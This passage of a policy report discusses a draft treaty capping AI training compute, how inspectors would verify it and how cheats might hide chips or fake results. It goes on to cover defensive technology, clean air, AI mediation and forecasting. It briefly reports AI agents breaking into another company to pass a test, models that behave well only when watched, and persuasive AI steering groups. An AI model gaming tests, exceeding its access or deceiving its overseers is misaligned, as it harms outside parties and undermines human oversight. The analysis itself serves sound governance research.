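| Limit | 10²⁴ operations for a new model, 10²³ for further training of an old one | None of its own; it covers work that keeps thousands of advanced chips busy for months |
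| Inspectors | Americans and Chinese, plus a technical body for the coalition | A government body or a third party |
| What they inspect | Chip factories, computing sites, training code and data, and researchers' work | Chips, the data passing between them, their power use, and staff |
| After a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Governments choose; options run from asking for an explanation to sanctions or an attack |

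### How many chips a limit allows

An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the standard precision the draft uses, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If it averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it does about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips to finish in that time.

That number falls as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability drops by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers would need a ninth as much.

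| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | H100s needed two years later for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 3,600 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 360 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 36 |

A fixed limit therefore becomes less restrictive over time. After two years, a developer that trained up to a limit of 10²⁶ would get a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ at the start.

Smaller sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably manageable. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. With servers and cooling, 32,000 H100s draw roughly 45 megawatts, but 320 draw less than half a megawatt, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial building. The draft's limit of 10²⁴ leaves a wide safety margin, but a secret project could exceed it at a site that is hard to detect.

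Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could keep without declaring them, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations at the rate above. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic. Both figures are for today's methods. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, within three years those 16 chips could train in 90 days a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now.

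The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 16 chips would need more than seven years to catch up instead of three. But progress can come in jumps. By one estimate the draft cites, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

This ban is the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can develop a better method without a building that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and note that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They think inspectors should monitor the most advanced models so that societies have time to prepare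 before others can build the same thing. That aim is more realistic, but it would not provide the decades that Scher and colleagues want.

One assumption behind the draft also looks outdated. It mainly restricts training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models would speed up AI research much. Less than a year later, the employees' letter warned that companies may be close to automating that research. If finished models can do it, inspectors also have to know what those models are working on, which Scher and colleagues concede might be impossible to check.

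### Which checks exist

No single check would catch every violation, so both groups combine several. If three independent checks each had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a secret project, at least one would detect it about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³). Real checks are not fully independent, because a government that hides a building can also choose who works there.

| Check | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
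|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip production and sales | Where new chips go | Could start soon, because few firms make them | Smuggling, and chips sold earlier |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large unexplained sites | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips and tampering | Methods exist, but inspectors need access | Inspectors have to know where to look |
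| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Anything that staff know about | Ready | Small, loyal teams |
| Data taps and power sensors attached to chips | Work that the owner did not declare | Needs research, and perhaps millions of devices | Limited precision |
| Security features inside chips | Exactly what the chips did | Two to five years to develop, plus installation | Hackers have beaten similar features |

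Records of new chips would be useful because few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, so the records may become less useful.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are used for. A developer could give them its code, data and copies of the model saved during training. The inspectors would pick stretches of training between saved copies at random, repeat them on computers they trust, and check whether the results nearly match. If 5 per cent of the stretches were false, repeating 60 of them would give the inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch. They would also compare the site's power use with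 what the declared work should need, to check whether the chips were doing undeclared work as well. Baker and colleagues warn that developers might fake results that pass the retraining test, and that researchers have not fully solved the problem of detecting undeclared work.

Companies and governments will not hand their models to a rival's inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on computers that the inspectors control, inside a building that the inspected side guards. The guards would let out little more than the result, such as pass or fail.

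Chips that record their own work could eventually replace many of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing features able to withstand secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years, though weaker versions might take only months. Adding the features to existing chips might take another one or two years, while making enough new chips with them might take four. The tamper-resistant features would therefore be in place in three years at the earliest, and by then, at the present trend, the computation needed for a given capability would have fallen 27-fold. Until the features are ready, inspectors would have to stay on site, and members would have to switch off any chips whose use could not be checked.

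Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, released in 2023. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a hand-picked team of 20. The 94 per cent figure may be too high for a closed society, since the huge Soviet biological weapons programme had run for well over a decade before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

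### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Supporters of such agreements often cite the IAEA, which checks declared nuclear material. Scher and colleagues note that it monitors more than 700 sites with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Like enriched uranium, AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make in secret, so inspectors could track them with many of the same methods.

But a bomb takes about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970. Inspectors count 8 kg as enough for one bomb. If that amount fell by two-thirds every year, they would be looking for less than 1 kg after two years. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas the owner of a computer can delete the records of what it did. Counting chips is not enough, because the same chips can train a banned model or run a permitted one. Training usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than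 running a model does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables between chips, but new training methods might get around this.

Chip inspectors could easily repeat the nuclear inspectors' failure in Iraq. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024 alone. If owners hid 1 per cent of these, the 15,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in two days and one of 10²⁶ in about six months. The draft therefore requires governments to trace chips sold before the agreement, using sales records, mandatory declarations and police investigations. This should work well in countries that want to comply. If a government is hiding the chips, finding them would depend on other countries' spies, on whom the IAEA has often relied too.

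The draft also has to meet a higher standard than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many people count as a success even though four countries outside it have nuclear weapons. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the draft agreement would fail if even one project anywhere succeeded in building it.

### What a cheat could gain

A government might also break the agreement openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Other countries would know at once but would have only a few weeks to act. By contrast, North Korea did not test a bomb until 14 years after inspectors caught it lying about its plutonium.

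Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might force a country that cheated to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because people would lose too much useful computing, and they hope that keeping the chips in known places will make them easier to disable. If a country cheated openly, its rivals would still have their own chips and could resume training, which would reduce what the country gained but restart the race.

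Members could put pressure on smaller countries by refusing to sell chips to anyone outside the agreement, much as members of the ozone treaty restricted trade in CFCs. Sanctions might work too. But a military or cyber attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, so each would probably doubt that the other would order one unless desperate. The agreement would last between those two only as long as both preferred it to a race.

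The draft's voting rules could also cause delays. Its executive council, which begins with only the United States and China, approves surprise inspections and generally acts by consensus. Unless these inspections are exempt from the consensus rule, either government could block an inspection of its own sites.

### Who would control the inspectors

Every other country would have to open its computing sites to inspection but would have no vote on the council. The council could also require switches that disable chips remotely, and governments would track AI researchers. A government could use these powers to spy on companies or punish critics.

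Scher and colleagues reply that the present course could concentrate power far more, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. People who doubt that are being asked to accept real surveillance to prevent a danger they consider speculative.

Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of remote switches. They would also exempt anyone who doesn't have thousands of advanced chips. Under the 16-chip rule, inspectors would have to visit many universities and small firms, whereas a threshold in the thousands would mostly affect large companies and governments. The higher threshold would be much easier to defend politically, but it would leave more room for secret projects.

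### What a halt would cost

A long halt would also delay any benefits of better models. Suppose they would save a million lives a year. A ten-year halt would then lead to 10 million deaths that they could have prevented, about 0.125 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, which would easily justify the halt if it removed most of that risk. But a badly enforced halt might remove little of the risk, or even increase it by giving the lead to the least careful developer.

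The draft would limit what people lose by letting them keep using existing models and by exempting work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Some exemptions could allow supervised training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Exemptions would give developers a reason to describe a general-purpose model as, for example, a medical one, so inspectors would have to judge what a model could do as well as how much computing it took.

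Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement, and they suggest building up to it in stages. Members might declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within the first ten days and sites with more than 10,000 over the next 30 days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 set a precedent by leaving out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Governments could likewise begin with a limit near 10²⁶ operations, which they have a fair chance of checking now, and lower it as their methods improve. But starting slowly would give a government planning to cheat more time to hide its chips.

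## Research that builds defences and better judgement first

A slowdown in AI would only give people more time, which they would have to use to prepare. The main proposal for how to prepare is differential technology development, which means developing protective technologies first. This can start without a treaty, because one government or foundation can pay for a defence whatever others do.

### Choosing what comes first

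In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He argued that people probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that a ban is especially likely to be broken if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for CFCs, but a single violation could be fatal if somebody built destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild. People can still influence which technologies arrive first. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

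Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for governments, companies and charities that fund research. They suggest delaying or halting some technologies that increase a risk and favouring those that reduce it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on their paper, gives examples of three kinds of risk-reducing technology:

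- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for power stations.
- Defensive technologies protect people without changing it, as seat belts do for cars.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for CFCs did.

Substitutes for harmful technologies have perhaps the best record. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total shipped has doubled. The countries that subsidised early panels made later ones cheaper for everybody, including countries that cared little about the climate.

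Encryption is a good example of building a defence early. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the codes that protect most internet traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first replacements in August 2024, before anybody was known to have built such a machine. But organisations still have to install the new codes, and until they do, spies can store their messages to read later if such a computer is built.

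Sandberg also points out that a defence needs only one willing funder, which gives it an advantage over a ban that any one laboratory can break. If ten foundations each have an independent one-in-five chance of backing a useful project, the chance that at least one will is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### Defence without a protector

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that defensive technology should also avoid concentrating power. He first set out his view in an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He worries that when attacking is easier than defending, somebody will offer protection and end up ruling everyone, so he prefers defences that people can run for themselves to anything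 like Bostrom's "freedom tags".

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that AI far beyond human ability may be only about five years away, which is too soon for speeding up good technologies to be enough. His first answer is to make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do. If that proved too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week.

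This proposal concedes a lot to the critics, because it combines defence with a slowdown. Any one of the three bodies could also stop every such chip in the world by withholding its signature. That makes a pause easy to start, but it is hard to reconcile with Buterin's distrust of central control.

Nielsen uses "coceleration" to mean speeding up safety and capability together. He wants this to include the kinds of safety that markets don't supply, and changes to the world outside the AI system. Public and charitable money should do the most good when spent on these, since companies already have reason to make products that obey their customers.

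*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that defences are unlikely to work well enough in every area where they are needed. If there were five catastrophic technologies and each defence had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 33 per cent. This is a strong argument against relying on defences alone, though it gives little reason to avoid building any one of them.

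### Cleaner indoor air

Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a defence acts directly on the danger, improves on existing technology and spreads easily. Cleaner indoor air meets all three conditions. Measles, flu and COVID-19 spread largely through shared indoor air. Building managers can bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air, or kill germs with ultraviolet lamps. These measures work against germs nobody has identified yet, so they can protect people on the first day of an outbreak, long before a vaccine exists.

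Engineers estimate the benefit with the Wells–Riley equation:

P = 1 − e^(−qbt/Q)

Here P is a person's chance of infection, q is the number of infectious doses a sick person breathes out per hour, b is how much air each person breathes per hour, t is the time in hours and Q is the supply of clean air per hour. Suppose a sick pupil breathes out 25 doses an hour, and 25 classmates each breathe half a cubic metre of air an hour for five hours. With 250 cubic metres of clean air an hour, each classmate has a 22 per cent chance of infection, so five or six would catch the disease. Two portable filters that together add 500 cubic metres an hour would cut the chance to 8 per cent and the number of infections to two.

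The equation assumes that the air is well mixed, so it understates the danger of sitting beside the sick pupil. The filters also do nothing on the bus or at home. If half of all infections happened in rooms with filters like these, total infections would fall by about 32 per cent. A flu outbreak in which each case would otherwise infect 1.3 others would then shrink, because each case would infect only about 0.9. For a virus like the original strain of COVID-19, the number infected by each case would fall from about 3 to 2, so the outbreak would keep growing. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, people also put on masks when a pocket tester detects the virus.

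Experiments show that cleaning the air removes germs. In a hospital in Lima, Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a ward with tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35 per cent of the animals that breathed untreated air, but 9.5 per cent of those that breathed air from the ward while ultraviolet lamps were on.

The evidence from people is weaker. During a 1941 measles outbreak near Philadelphia, about 13 per cent of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much less benefit, possibly because children infected one another elsewhere. An Australian trial published in 2024 put air filters in residents' rooms at three care homes and found no clear reduction in respiratory infections. Another, published in 2025, tested ultraviolet lamps at four homes.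 Its main comparison was inconclusive, though a further analysis found about 12 per cent fewer infections.

These trials may have been too small. Suppose filters cut the share of pupils who fall ill in a winter from 30 to 24 per cent. Because classmates infect one another, each extra pupil in a class adds less information than a pupil from another class. On typical assumptions, a trial would need about 120 classrooms with filters and 120 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The filters would cost well under $100,000, though testing the pupils would cost much more.

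Installing filters widely would be fairly cheap too. If the two filters in the example cost $600 together, last five years and need $200 a year for electricity and replacement parts, they cost $320 a year, or about $12 per pupil. Covering the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools would cost about $600 million a year. However, filters can be noisy, and they don't work if teachers switch them off.

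The market is slow to provide clean air because customers can't see germs and rarely know where they caught a disease. A restaurant owner who buys filters pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the guests meet later. In an office, the landlord may pay for ventilation while the employer gains from fewer sick days. An American engineering society published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but it is binding only if a government or building owner adopts it.

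Governments could write such a standard into building codes, as they did with fire safety, starting with new schools and hospitals. Nielsen repeats an observation that a high-containment laboratory costs only a small multiple per square foot of what ordinary property costs in San Francisco. Ordinary buildings don't need that level of containment, but the comparison suggests that rich countries could make them much safer if they had to.

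### Watching without seeing everything

Many defences require somebody to watch for danger, and Nielsen worries that the watchers gain power over everyone else. He wants limits on that power built into the technology, so that people don't have to trust the authorities. He admits that nobody yet knows how to do this in general, but there are promising examples, such as the encrypted screening of DNA orders and a safeguard that physicists have designed for nuclear warheads.

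An inspector wants to know that a warhead due for dismantling is real, but its owner can't reveal the design. In a method that researchers at Princeton proposed in 2014, inspectors compare it with a warhead they already believe to be genuine, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile:

1. The owner secretly loads each detector with a count that complements the genuine warhead. Where that warhead would let 300 neutrons through, the owner loads 700.
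2. The inspectors fire neutrons through both warheads, each with its own set of detectors.
3. If the warheads match, every detector ends up at about 1,000, give or take 32 or so from random variation. This reveals nothing about the design.
4. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through at that point, its detector reads about 1,150.

The owner might load the detectors to suit a fake warhead, so the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead. If the owner has rigged one of two sets, there is a one-in-two chance that it ends up on the genuine warhead and exposes the fraud. After five rounds, the chance of catching the owner is 97 per cent.

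In 2016 the researchers showed that the method could distinguish different arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes without recording their shapes. No treaty has used it on real warheads. Inspectors would also need to be sure that the detectors had no hidden features and that the reference warhead was genuine.

Health officials have used privacy-protecting surveillance on a much larger scale. Phones running the contact-tracing app for England and Wales exchanged random codes when they were near one another. When a user tested positive, other phones checked whether they had received that person's codes, so the government did not need a list of who had met whom. About 28 per cent of the population used the app. A study in *Nature* estimated that it prevented either 284,000 or 594,000 infections in its first three months, depending on the method. The privacy protections also meant that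 officials learned less about where people were catching the virus.

### Helping people agree

Defences are of little use if people can't agree that a danger is serious enough to act on. In 2024 Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* that an AI mediator could help small groups find common ground, based on experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a group, usually of about five people, wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose a statement, then revised it after members criticised it.

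Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system also worked in a virtual citizens' assembly that aimed to represent the British population. The human mediators were participants paid to mediate, so the study does not show that AI mediates better than a professional. The preference for the AI's statements was modest, but an AI could mediate thousands of groups at once.

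In a larger test in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas for the city, and Google's AI tools helped summarise the results. At least 80 per cent of voters agreed on each of 2,370 ideas. This is good evidence that such tools can work at the scale of a town, but residents chose whether to take part and did not have to decide which ideas to pay for.

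Neither test was much like negotiations over weapons or AI. The American and Chinese governments understand each other's positions on chip exports fairly well and disagree because their interests conflict. A mediator can help them find a compromise only if there is one that both would accept.

### Forecasts from people and machines

Better forecasts could help governments notice dangers earlier. Yang and Sandberg describe an experiment in which a prediction market, where people bet on future events, predicted disease rates more accurately than extrapolation from past trends. Gambling laws and a lack of participants have limited such markets. Forecasting tournaments avoid the legal problem by rewarding accuracy without bets, and the best teams consistently beat individual experts on short- and medium-term questions.

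AI models have been catching up with these forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081, and the best model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028.

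Using many AI forecasters may help less than it seems. Yang and Sandberg stress that groups do worse when their members think alike, and many AI forecasters rely on the same few models. If 20 forecasters each have a typical error of 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is typically off by about 2 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average is still typically off by 9 points.

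Forecasters of both kinds also learn from questions that resolve within months. Nobody can build a track record of predicting events that end civilisation, so skill at predicting elections or disease rates is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting such events.

### AI that does safety research

AI could also speed up safety research. Anthropic has been studying automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that look for ways to make other AI systems behave as people intend. Agents can run many experiments at once, so even mediocre ones might save researchers a lot of time if people could tell which results to trust.

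Automated safety research is easiest to check when a result has a clear score, such as how often a safeguard blocks attacks that the research agent has never seen. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident broke into another company while trying to pass a test, and an automated safety researcher might likewise find a method that scores well but fails in practice. Hiding the test cases and having independent people repeat the experiments would reduce this risk. It would be much harder to check whether a method works on a future model that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching.

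Human checking may therefore become the bottleneck. If agents produce 1,000 results a month and a careful check takes two working days, checking them all would take about 100 full-time researchers. A company in a hurry would be tempted to let AI do the checking too.

### When a defence helps the attacker

Protective research can itself be dangerous. In a competition that ended in 2025, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $150 per task. Attackers could use similar systems to find flaws to exploit. Defenders have the advantage if they search first and repair quickly, but many hospitals and small firms take months to install repairs.

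Biology may favour attackers over defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a pathogen that copies itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study with a similar conclusion and warns that AI may increase the attackers' advantage. Promoting cleaner air is much safer than promoting research on new viruses, because air filters give an attacker almost no help.

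Funders also have to guess what a discovery will lead to. Sandberg describes how Soviet military censors saw no important use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on how surfaces reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth aircraft.

It is just as hard to know which order of inventions would be safest. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people manage other dangers. Many people who now favour differential technology development want to delay superintelligence until people know how to control it. Both positions follow from the same principle, so the principle alone can't settle the order. It is much easier to apply to a defence that is useful whichever technology comes first, such as clean air.

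Tools that help groups agree carry a different danger, since a system that can predict which statement will win a group over could also steer the group. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg's team found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

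These results show that agreement is a poor measure of success, because a persuasive system could lead a group to agree on something false. They don't show that the British mediator manipulated anyone. A public body that uses an AI mediator should still publish its instructions, let outsiders test whether it favours one side, and check what participants believe is true before and after the mediation. It could also have mediators from rival developers summarise the same opinions.

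### Who pays, and what would speed this up

Governments and charities pay for much of this work, usually in fairly small amounts. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set aside £59 million for a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The British AI Security Institute started a fund for alignment research in 2025 with £15 million. That year the American charity Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research through a single call for proposals. Private investors also fund some of the work. 80,000 Hours reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme, inspired by Buterin's essay, that offered $250,000 of investment.

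Researchers also have reasons to study attacks rather than defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined 16 surveys of AI security research and found that 11 cited more papers on attacks than on defences, by as much as 34 to 1. The imbalance partly reflects the choice of topics, since the most lopsided surveys each covered a particular type of attack. Attack research also helps defenders find weaknesses. But one successful attack is enough for a paper, while a convincing defence has to withstand many attacks, so funders probably need to reward defence research directly.

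Defences that already exist, such as clean air, need buyers as well as research grants. A government could create demand by announcing that all its new buildings will meet an infection standard from a fixed date, which would give manufacturers a reason to make filters quieter and cheaper. For defences that haven't been invented yet, governments could promise to buy a set quantity of anything that passes a public test, such as a lamp that cuts infections by a third in a large trial.

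Buterin also suggests making the owners of computers and laboratories liable for part of the damage if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would encourage insurers to demand better security, but it could punish a victim such as Hugging Face for somebody else's mistake. The rule would be fairer to owners if they were liable only when they had ignored basic precautions, and if the AI's developer paid the rest.
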